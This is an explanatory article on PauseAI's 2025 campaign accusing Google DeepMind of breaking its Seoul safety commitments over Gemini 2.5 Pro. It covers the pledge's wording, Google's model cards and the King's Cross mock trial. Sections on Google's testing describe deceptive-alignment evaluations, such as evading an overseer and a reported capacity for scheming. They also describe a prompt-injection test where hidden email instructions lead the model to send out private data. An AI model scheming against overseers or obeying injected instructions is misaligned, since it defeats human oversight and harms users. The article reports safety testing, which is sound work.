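# PauseAI's 2025 campaign over Google DeepMind's Seoul safety commitments

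## The Seoul pledge, Google DeepMind and PauseAI

In 2025 PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Google and 15 other companies had agreed to these eight voluntary paragraphs at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The accusation concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model that Google opened to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing a report on its safety tests. PauseAI staged a mock trial near the company's London office on 30 June and, on 29 August, published a letter of complaint from about 60 UK parliamentarians. Google DeepMind rejected the accusation, and a spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul.

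Before PauseAI's campaign, Fortune had already connected the missing report to the Seoul commitments in *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (9 April 2025). PauseAI's own statement of the case, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, is more careful than its title suggests. In it, the group says that Google violated "the spirit" of one paragraph and "explicitly violated" another. The strength of its case therefore depends largely on how those paragraphs are worded and what kind of promise they were.

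### From Bletchley to Seoul

The commitments grew out of a series of AI safety summits that the British government began at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 28 governments present signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes as a non-binding communiqué on closer cooperation over AI risks. At a smaller meeting on the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with industry leaders. Google and Google DeepMind appear separately on the list of those present. According to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants acknowledged that developers and governments must assess the risks of new models "before and after they are deployed".

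Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the same meeting, and several developers agreed to let the institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to this had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly. Early access for the institute later became one of the points of dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the companies had agreed to it at Bletchley, and the text they accepted in Seoul did not include it.

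Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the official summit page, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and TIME both place it in February 2024. On the summit's first day, the two governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the commitments. Going by the nationalities in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, nine were American: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. Samsung Electronics and Naver signed from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025 to add organisations. MLex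 (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, which brings the total to 20.

The text of the commitments lists "Google" among the signatories, without naming Google DeepMind. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind" and quotes Google DeepMind's general counsel, Tom Lue, welcoming the agreement. This leaves little doubt that the commitments covered Google DeepMind as well as its parent company.

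On the second day of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe AI risks, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records. PauseAI's complaint does not rest on this agreement, which is separate from the companies' pledge.

No jurisdiction enforced the companies' commitments, as PauseAI itself says when it sets out the charge. Several people who praised the commitments in May 2024 saw them as a step towards firmer measures. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, said in the government's press release that the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was more modest, expecting the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. When Computer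 Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory rules, a spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Britain had not adopted the firmer measures by the time of the dispute. Peter Kyle, technology secretary at the time, had promised while campaigning in 2024 to make the biggest developers share their safety tests. According to TIME, reports emerged in February 2025 that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought to move closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. A company that broke the Seoul commitments therefore risked embarrassment and perhaps losing some goodwill in Whitehall, but faced no penalty under them. The only remaining use for the text was Garfinkel's, as a standard by which outsiders could judge companies, and PauseAI used it that way.

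### What the companies promised

The document has a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three headings called "outcomes", and a few definitions. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) with its wording as of September 2024, before four more companies joined.

In the preamble, the companies promise to develop and deploy their models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies also affirm their commitment to current best practices. One is red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack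 a model to find its weaknesses. Another is to "publicly report" the capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses of models or systems.

Much of the coverage uses the words "publicly report", usually applying them to more than the text does. Nolan and TIME both describe a promise to report capabilities and risk assessments, but the clause in the preamble covers capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Risk assessments appear first in paragraph I, and any duty to be open about them comes from paragraph VII, which has exceptions that the preamble lacks.

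Paragraph I says companies will assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". The wording on evaluations is weaker, using "should" instead of "will": risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". External evaluations are safety tests by people outside the developer. The text gives independent evaluators, home governments and other bodies those governments consider suitable as examples. It is unclear whether a company must commission such tests or only consider any that exist. Paragraph I also doesn't mention publication, so, read alone, it would allow a company to do a thorough assessment and keep it private.

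Paragraphs II to VI are mostly about the safety framework. Companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable", explain how they will keep risks below them, and say what they will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to keep investing in their ability to do this, and to assign staff and internal responsibility for it. These provisions received most of the praise in 2024. They matter less to the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, except that paragraph VII refers back to them.

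Paragraph VII is the general transparency clause. Companies will "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)", which includes the risk assessment in paragraph I. A company may withhold information if publishing it "would increase risk" or would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". As worded, the proportionality test could apply to both exceptions or only to commercial secrets. The company should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". The text appoints nobody else to weigh these considerations, so the company does it. Computer Weekly singled out this limit on the transparency promise in its report on the announcement.

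Paragraph VIII supports PauseAI's complaint most directly. In it, each company promises to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics, civil society and the general public take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its safety framework and its adherence to that framework. The words "if at all" mean that a company may involve no outsiders and still comply, provided it says so. Paragraph VII contains exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy, but paragraph VIII does not repeat them.

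Even paragraph VIII leaves room for interpretation. It refers to "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", in the plural. PauseAI takes that to mean a statement for each model, naming any governments involved. A company could also read it as asking for one general account of how it works with outsiders, published once and updated occasionally. The intended audience is also unclear, since paragraph VII specifies "public" transparency, while paragraph VIII says only "explain", under a heading about transparency to "external actors, including governments".

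The document ends with two definitions. It defines "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The commitments apply only to frontier AI, so a developer can avoid them by arguing that a new model falls short of the frontier. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2025 for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, which it called "not a frontier model". That argument would have been hard to reconcile with Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google said the model beat its competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins".

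"Home governments" means the government of the country where the organisation has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, and TechRepublic lists it as an American signatory, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The passages about consulting or informing home governments therefore refer to the US government if one goes by the name in the commitments, but arguably to the British government as well if one goes by the double name in the press release. This ambiguity does not affect paragraph VIII, which refers to "governments" without the word "home", so a company that involves the British state in its testing has promised to explain that involvement wherever it is headquartered.

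### What the text lacks

The commitments do not define deployment, although the duty in paragraph I depends on what the word means. In ordinary speech, a company deploys a model when it makes it available for use. But developers release models in stages, first to selected testers, then to the public under a provisional label, and then as finished commercial products. The signatories did not specify which stage counts. Google called its March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". PauseAI holds that a model is deployed once the public can use it.

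The document also sets no deadline for reporting on a model. Its only date is the French summit, by which companies had to publish their safety frameworks. The words "before deploying" mean that a risk assessment must exist by the day of deployment, but no sentence specifies whether the public must be able to read about it that day, three weeks later or at the end of a product cycle.

The signatories did not commit to giving any particular institute access to their models, before or after release. They could comply with the Seoul text without ever sending a model to the British government's testers, as long as they explained what outside involvement there was. They also did not create a body to hear complaints. Under the preamble, their approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they will give their reasons in public updates.

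### The institute, the laboratory and the campaigners

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain launched it at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute. Kyle changed the name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to a UK government press release. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and "pre-deployment access to leading AI models", meaning that its testers get some models before the public does. It was part of the technology department at the time of the dispute, but its government page now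 places it in the Cabinet Office.

Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. That is part of why reporters asked whether Google had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and why people noticed when its spokesperson did not answer.

Most of the argument in the press was about the model card, a paper in which a developer sets out key information about how it built and tested a model. Some developers call it a system card. Google usually summarises its safety tests there. The term does not appear in the Seoul commitments, and the only document they name is the safety framework. The case that Google had to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 therefore has to rest on the general wording of the preamble and paragraph VII, or on other promises Google had made. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center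 for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy organisation, pointed Fortune to the company's 2023 commitments to the Biden administration and its later pledge to follow a G7 code of conduct on AI. PauseAI mentions both, but it based its campaign on the Seoul commitments.

Google DeepMind develops Gemini. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The parliamentarians' letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), is addressed to its chief executive, Sir Demis Hassabis. The company's London headquarters were a major reason PauseAI targeted it. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies' apparent violations also worried the group, but that it concentrated on Google because it was close by.

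Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about the existential risks of AI. He now chairs its board. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It protested outside the Bletchley summit that November and coordinated demonstrations in thirteen countries ahead of the Seoul summit. A year after Seoul, it was campaigning to hold Google DeepMind to the safety commitments made there.

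The British branch was tiny when the campaign began. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) recalls that its largest protest until then had drawn fewer than 50 people and that he ran the chapter largely by himself. It was then a division of the international organisation, which paid its costs. Even in 2026 he put the annual budget at around £100,000 and counted about 20 volunteers who did more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month.

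What the group wants goes far beyond safety reports. In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls for a pause on training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, unless its safety can be guaranteed. It counts a system as more powerful if it meets any one of three tests:

- more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training;
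- capabilities that its developers can expect to exceed GPT-4's.

A treaty would create an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to approve large training runs and deployments. The treaty would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The 2024 text also urges individual countries to act "right now". The British branch has since taken a softer position on that point. In PauseAI's 2026 *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI*, Miller says that no serious advocate wants Britain to shut down its AI industry unilaterally, and asks for an international agreement.

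Google could hardly have trained Gemini 2.5 Pro under such a pause. The 2025 campaign asked for much less. On its page for the June demonstration, *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI says its "ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development", then asks Google for three things: to treat a model as deployed once it is publicly accessible, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to say for each release which government agencies and independent testers took part, and when. The first two would add a definition and a deadline that the Seoul text lacks. The third is close to paragraph VIII of that text, but adds names and dates.

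Miller explains why a group with such large aims would spend a summer on lesser measures. He writes that PauseAI UK sometimes pushes for them because they improve safety directly and can also add to the group's influence and credibility. His example is the letter to Hassabis, which in his view "helped to establish our voice in British AI policy".

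## Google's safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and last updated its model card on 27 June. In between, it published a first card, expanded and corrected it, and issued a technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family. Google disclosed more over time, but much of the dispute is about two things it left out. Up to and including the technical report, it named no outside tester and gave no date for its own tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.

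| Date (2025) | Days since release | What Google published | What it added about safety and outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | No model card and no safety results |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card | Five automated comparisons with an older model; no dangerous-capability results; no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | 34 | Updated model card | Dangerous-capability results; a mention of unnamed "third party external testers" |
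| 9 May | 45 | Updated model card | Corrected results for the March model; a partial retest of a newer version; nothing more on outside testers |
| 17 June | 84 | Technical report | New dangerous-capability results; a summary of findings by unnamed outside groups; a mention of "a government body" |
| 27 June | 94 | Updated model card | A referral to the technical report for details |

The date of 28 April comes from PauseAI, and Google's next card supports it indirectly. On 9 May, Google corrected a chart and a table entry in the card's section on dangerous capabilities. The 16 April card has no such section, so Google must have added it between those dates. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, gives only the latest date for each card, which is 27 June for this model.

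### The first model card

Google revealed little about the model at launch. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists its architecture, size, training methods and training data as undisclosed. On 9 April, 15 days after launch, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published a model card.

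Google published a model card a week later. Much of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes the model and its scores on ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The safety results are in a table of five automated tests, which compare the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's content rules cover things like hate speech and sexually explicit material. The new model broke them less often, by 3.6 percentage points on text prompts, 2.1 points across several languages and 4.2 points on prompts with images. It also scored better on the tone of its refusals and on following instructions safely. A model could do well on all five tests and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

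Google tests for dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The April model card mentions the FSF once, in a list of the types of evaluation Google carried out, and contains no results from it. In the card's introduction, Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

Google also wrote in this card that its evaluations "were held prior to release". Taken literally, this includes the FSF tests, which are in the list that follows. But Google didn't specify which release it meant. It had released the model as "Experimental" on 25 March, and the card is for Gemini 2.5 Pro "Preview". By 9 May, Google had dropped the phrase, writing only that the evaluations helped "improve the model and inform decision-making". The updated card still says that an internal council reviewed test data and made release decisions.

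Experts criticised the first card within a day or two. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Bankston, the AI governance adviser, who called it "meager". He thought the missing results suggested that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests and still had not finished them in mid-April. He said Google might instead have done the tests but now had a policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users.

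The record doesn't show which explanation was right. Google said in the card that it would publish a technical report once per model family, after general availability, which resembles the policy Bankston suspected. But it released dangerous-capability results on 28 April, well before general availability, so it can't have had a blanket rule against publishing them earlier. Bankston also worried about reporting only once per family, because developers fine-tune models for particular jobs, such as coding, and a fine-tuned version can behave quite differently from the original.

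*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) cites two other critics. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said the model card contained too little and came too late for anyone to use it to verify Google's public safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. He hoped Google would start reporting more often, including on models it had not yet deployed publicly.

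According to Gülen, both men also noted that the card did not mention the FSF. A copy dated 16 April mentions it in the single bullet point described above. Either they overlooked it or Google added it without changing the date. Their broader complaint is still valid, because an outsider can learn very little from a list of tests without the results.

### How Google tests for dangerous capabilities

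Google explains its method in the 9 May version of the card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which runs to 17 pages. The FSF covers four areas of risk. In each, Google defines one or more critical capability levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** A model reaches the CCL if it gives an actor with few resources enough help to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.
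- **Cybersecurity.** The "autonomy" CCL is a drastic cut in the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, for example through full automation. The "uplift" CCL is help that makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper.
- **Machine learning research.** The autonomy CCL is full automation of AI research at a competitive cost. The uplift CCL is a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example to twice its pace in 2020–2024.
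- **Deceptive alignment.** This is the risk that a model secretly works against the people overseeing it. At level 1, it understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control. At level 2, Google can't rule this out even when it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

Google's definitions of its critical capability levels (CCLs) are too broad to test directly. For example, no experiment can show whether a model would double the pace of AI research, so Google tests it on smaller tasks that require some of the same skills. Google then compares the scores with an alert threshold, which it sets "significantly below" the CCL.

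If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that its successors won't reach the CCL before the next regular round of tests. If a model crosses it, Google draws up a response plan that includes more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Google also runs tests outside the regular schedule after an exceptional jump in capabilities. An alert is therefore a warning about future models, and Google can release a model that triggered one without breaking its own framework.

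Outsiders can't check these judgements very closely, because the text of the card gives the scores and Google's conclusion but no numerical value for any alert threshold.

### Results for the March model

Google concluded that the March model had reached none of the CCLs but had crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift.

The cyber tests are mostly "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Google rates them as easy (the level of a college student), medium (a graduate student) or hard (an experienced professional). It used two sets of tests, an autonomous offence suite that combines existing challenges and a newer benchmark that tests four skills real attackers need: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google repeated the newer tests on the 6 May version of the model, labelled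 05-06. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report of 17 June, gives another set of results.

| Challenges solved | March model (03-25) | May version (05-06) | June report (up to 06-05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous offence, easy | 75 of 76 | no result | 74 of 76 |
| Autonomous offence, medium | 10 of 13 | no result | 11 of 13 |
| Autonomous offence, hard | 1 of 13 | no result | 1 of 13 |
| Key skills, easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
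| Key skills, medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Key skills, hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The most striking score, 75 out of 76, has little bearing on the alert, because Google uses the autonomous offence suite only for the autonomy CCL. Google reasons that a model that fails the suite's hard challenges can't be ready to run whole attacks by itself, and the March model solved one of those 13. But a model that can't attack alone may still save a human attacker a lot of time, so Google uses the key-skills benchmark as its rough measure of uplift. The March model solved a third of the hard challenges in that benchmark.

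In the technical report, Google adds that it let the model try each challenge 10 to 50 times and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a sensible way to look for danger, since an attacker can also try repeatedly, but it makes comparisons between models less reliable. In the June results for the key-skills benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro had more chances to succeed because it got 30 to 50 attempts, while other models got 10 to 30.

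Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks using multiple-choice questions and open questions graded by experts. The multiple-choice questions test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so a low score is reassuring but a high score is inconclusive. The model beat earlier Gemini models on all the benchmarks, and the experts found some of its answers precise and potentially usable. Google decided that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) because it did not "consistently or completely" get a user past the main bottlenecks.

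Google also noted that people could already have obtained many of the same answers from Gemini 2.0, a point it repeated in the June report. *Gemini 2.5 Pro From 0506 to 0605*, a review of that report on the forum LessWrong, objects that if Google measures each model against the previous one, the danger could grow in small steps without any of them looking alarming. Google's own definition in the May card supports the objection. A footnote sets the baseline for this CCL as someone who uses no generative AI at all, so Gemini 2.0's abilities should not affect the result.

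For machine learning research, Google used five of the seven challenges in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take a human expert several hours. It rescaled each raw score $y$ as $(y - y_s)/(y_r - y_s)$, where $y_s$ is the score of the poor solution the model starts from and $y_r$ is the score of a good human solution. A result of 0 means no improvement, and 1 matches the human solution. The March model averaged 0.73, but the text of the same card gives its performance as "roughly 10-30%" of an expert's. Google says it recalculated the chart and the table entry with a different method, so the lower figure is probably left over from the previous version.

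The deceptive alignment tests measure stealth and situational awareness separately. In one stealth challenge, the model handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, provided an overseer doesn't notice. In one situational awareness challenge, it must change its own settings to access a tool. The March model solved two of five stealth challenges and two of eleven situational awareness challenges. Google judged it not competent enough at both to reach level 1.

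### The argument from Gemini 2.0

Before giving any of these results, Google makes a claim based on an earlier model. It says that its results for Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below every CCL. The argument has four steps:

1. Google sets each alert threshold well below the corresponding CCL.
2. Capabilities improve fairly continuously, so a model developed before the next round of tests won't jump across the whole gap.
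3. Gemini 2.0 stayed below the alert thresholds. Google doesn't state this outright, but the argument needs it.
4. Gemini 2.5 is therefore unlikely to reach a CCL, even if nobody has tested it yet.

Step 2 matters most, and it is least reliable when a new model is much better than the last one. In the technical report, Google says it ran the full set of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model showed "marked improvements across the board" over Gemini 2.0 Pro. So at some point Google decided that the older model's results were not enough.

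The conclusion held up because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no CCL, but the model did cross the alert threshold for cyber uplift. If Gemini 2.0 had been below that threshold, a single generation had used up part of the safety margin, which is meant to absorb such increases. Google later stated the assumption more cautiously. In May it wrote that "we can assume" models developed before the next tests will not reach a CCL, and in June only that they are "unlikely" to.

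The public could not have checked step 3 at the time of the release. If Woodside was right that Google had published no dangerous-capability results since June 2024, it had published none for Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind's index lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a note there explains that the model was released only as experimental. For deceptive alignment, the comparison is weak even with both sets of results, because Google had improved the tests so much since Gemini 2.0 that it said the two sets could not be compared.

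The 17-page card doesn't give a date for the FSF tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which makes it harder to judge how much Google relied on this argument. The ordinary benchmark results are dated "as of May 2025". Google may have finished the FSF tests before 25 March and mentioned Gemini 2.0 as background, or it may have released the model based on the Gemini 2.0 results and tested it afterwards. The order matters because paragraph I of the Seoul commitments requires a risk assessment before deployment.

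Two details in the card are relevant, though neither settles the question. Google updated the March model's deceptive alignment results using new versions of the tests, so at least some of the published figures aren't the ones it had at release. For the next version, the 6 May model, Google repeated some of the cyber tests and entered "N/A" for the other three areas because the March model had not set off an alert in them. This shows that Google was willing to infer a new version's safety from its predecessor's results, although the update was within one generation, where assuming gradual progress is safer than it was between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

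### Which model the card describes

Google's labels made it hard to tell whether the April card covered the model it had released in March. The card's title includes "Preview", but Google had labelled the March release "Experimental". If these had been different models, Google could have argued that the card was on time for a new product and that the March release was a trial that didn't need one.

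A footnote in the 9 May version of the card shows that the April card covered the model released in March. Google writes there that it now uses the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" for the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". The April card also contained evidence of this. Google had run the ordinary benchmarks on a model whose identifier contains "exp-03-25", and the column of scores is headed "Experimental 03-25". The first safety document for the March release therefore came out 22 days after the public got the model.

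The same model's safety scores also differ considerably between the two cards. In April, Google reported that violations on prompts with images were 4.2 percentage points below those of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May it put the difference at 0.8 points. The gain in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3, while the improvement on text prompts grew from 3.6 to 7.0. Google explains that it had improved its tests and warns against comparing the results with earlier cards. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that small differences in these tables reflect the test as much as the model.

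### The technical report

Google dated the technical report 17 June, 84 days after the model's March release. By then it had released two more previews, on 6 May and 5 June. The LessWrong review criticised Google for repeatedly releasing new versions of a frontier model with "no real explanation".

The report again covers every part of the FSF, with higher results in several places. The model solved half of the hard key-skills challenges, which Google called "surprisingly high aptitude". On RE-Bench, its best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human ones. Google still found that the model had reached no CCL and, in machine learning research, no alert threshold. Google said it had set that threshold above human performance because AI systems can match people especially easily on short, self-contained tasks.

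In May, Google had argued that the model could hardly speed up AI research because its typical performance was so far below that of experts. By June the gap had narrowed, and Google argued instead that the model hadn't reached the threshold. Google may have set that threshold long before, but it hadn't given a number, so outsiders can't tell. For the research uplift CCL, Google had no dedicated test and answered "likely no". The LessWrong review praised Google for admitting that uncertainty.

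Google also published test results on prompt injection, a more everyday danger. In its test, an attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions, and the model reads them when the user asks for a summary of recent messages. The attack succeeds if the model then emails the user's private information to the attacker. Google tried three automated methods of writing the instructions, and the best attack from each succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61.4%, 63.8% and 30.8% of 500 test scenarios. All three rates were well below those for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the LessWrong review called the news "quite poor", since even a small failure rate is serious in security.

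A customer connecting the model to an inbox would want to know about this sort of limitation, but neither the April nor the May card contains these figures. The content test results also look a little worse in June. Violations on prompts with images were 1.8 points higher than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whereas both cards had shown a decrease, although Google found none of the violations egregious.

Ten days later, Google updated the model card again. In its introduction, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the technical report for more detail.

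### Outside testers

The April card does not mention external testing, as PauseAI said. Google refers to evaluators "who sit outside of the model development team", but these are Google's own staff in a separate group. In the technical report, Google calls their work "'arms-length' internal evaluations".

The 9 May card mentions outsiders only in the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google says there that it runs such evaluations "internally and via third party external testers", and that it will "report solely on internal evaluations". It adds that the outside testers cover chemistry, where its own staff ran no open-ended tests. Leaving out the outsiders' findings is a meaningful omission, since they had looked at something Google had not. Google also describes the outside testing in the present tense, as a general practice, and doesn't quite say that anyone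 outside the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google said much more in the technical report, including that a small set of independent groups, among them civil society and commercial organisations, had tested the model for "a number of weeks". Google said it paid them for their time and let them design their own methods. They had "black-box" access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers but not look inside the model. Like other users of AI Studio, Google's developer platform, they could also turn off the safety filters.

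Google summarised their findings by subject:

- **Autonomy.** One group tested whether the model would deceive or sabotage in pursuit of a hidden goal. It found a capacity for scheming similar to that of other models, and too little ability to cause a catastrophe.
- **Cyber-attacks.** Testers found a capable model that had improved markedly on Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Experts played malicious actors trying to plan an attack. The model gave them accurate information in some scenarios, but its steps were too general to be of real use.
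- **Radiological and nuclear weapons.** The answers were accurate but lacked the technical detail needed to act on them.
- **Society.** Testers looked at radicalisation and harm to democracy. Google described the tests and passed the findings to its own teams, but did not publish them.

Google wrote these summaries and did not name the groups, so readers can't look up their reports or ask them whether they agree. Google's own experts also judged how severe each finding was and whether it crossed a CCL.

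The timing of the outside testing is a larger problem for Google. Google says the groups concentrated on the version dated 6 May, six weeks after the public release, and did not test the final version. It also says its testing programme covered "early versions" of the model, which could include the March release. According to PauseAI's dates, Google was already referring to outside testers on 28 April, before the May version was out. The testers may have had that version early, or they may have tested the March model without Google reporting the results. The report does not show that any outsider tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release on 25 March.

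PauseAI also claims that none of Google's documents up to June "state whether governments have been involved in testing". That is nearly right, but it overlooks a sentence in the technical report. Google says there that its general process is to bring in outside groups, "including domain experts and a government body", when a model has new capabilities or performs significantly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro meets that description by Google's own account, so the sentence implies that a government body tested it. But the section on the tests themselves describes the kinds of groups that took part and mentions no government. Google also does not name the government body or say when it had access to the model or what it found.

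## The protest of 30 June 2025 in King's Cross

On Monday 30 June, PauseAI held a mock trial of Google in London. About 60 people met near King's Cross station and walked to the Google DeepMind office, where they acted out the trial with a judge and a jury. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had published its technical report thirteen days earlier and still had not named the outside testers.

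Business Insider described the protest and counted the crowd. *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, Loubser's article in the local Islington Tribune, quoted four of the campaigners but gave no attendance figure.

### The speech and the trial

PauseAI had set the start for around 5.30pm, according to Foot's preview in the Tribune on 27 June, *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. Business Insider reported that Ella Hughes, PauseAI's organising director, said in a speech that AI companies face less regulation than sandwich shops. Shu (2025) used that comparison as the heading for her entry on the protest in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)*.

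Louis Bergman, one of the protesters, also compared AI with other trades, telling Loubser that AI companies should have "the same regulation a meat packer or a hairdresser has". Both comparisons were fair on one point, since Britain had no law that made developers test a model for severe risks before releasing it. Bergman also said that companies release AI "into the wild with no one looking at it at all", but by then Google had published its own test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a summary of outside groups' findings. PauseAI's formal complaint was about when those tests took place, who ran them and how late Google reported them.

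After the speech, the protesters walked to the DeepMind office in Handyside Street and held the mock trial outside. They chanted while employees watched. The trial's outcome is not evidence of whether Google broke a promise, but it made a dispute over the wording of a voluntary agreement simple enough for passers-by to follow.

Google gave the Tribune a general statement about its commitment to safety, identical to the one it had supplied for the preview a week earlier.

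### Who came, and how many

PauseAI had expected a bigger crowd. Before the event, it announced a protest "with more than 100 attendees" on its timeline of the dispute, and Foot reported the same expectation. The forecast probably came from online registrations. On 21 June, PauseAI's invitation on Luma, a website for organising events, showed "100 Going". The final number on that page is higher, and its label, "129 Went", makes it look like a record of attendance.

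Luma's "Went" figure seems to count everyone who signed up for an event, whether or not they came. PauseAI UK's Luma page for its training weekend, *PauseCon London 2025*, shows "96 Went". But Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, puts the number of volunteers there at around 60 in *One year of PauseAI UK*, and PauseAI gave it as "over 50" in a September 2025 newsletter. If Business Insider's count of around 60 people at the protest is right, fewer than half of the 129 who registered turned up.

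Two later descriptions agree with that count. Shu also gives about 60, though she may have taken the number from Business Insider. In March 2026, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* described "just a few dozen people". Sixty is therefore the best estimate of the crowd's size. The figure of "more than 100" was a forecast that PauseAI published before the protest.

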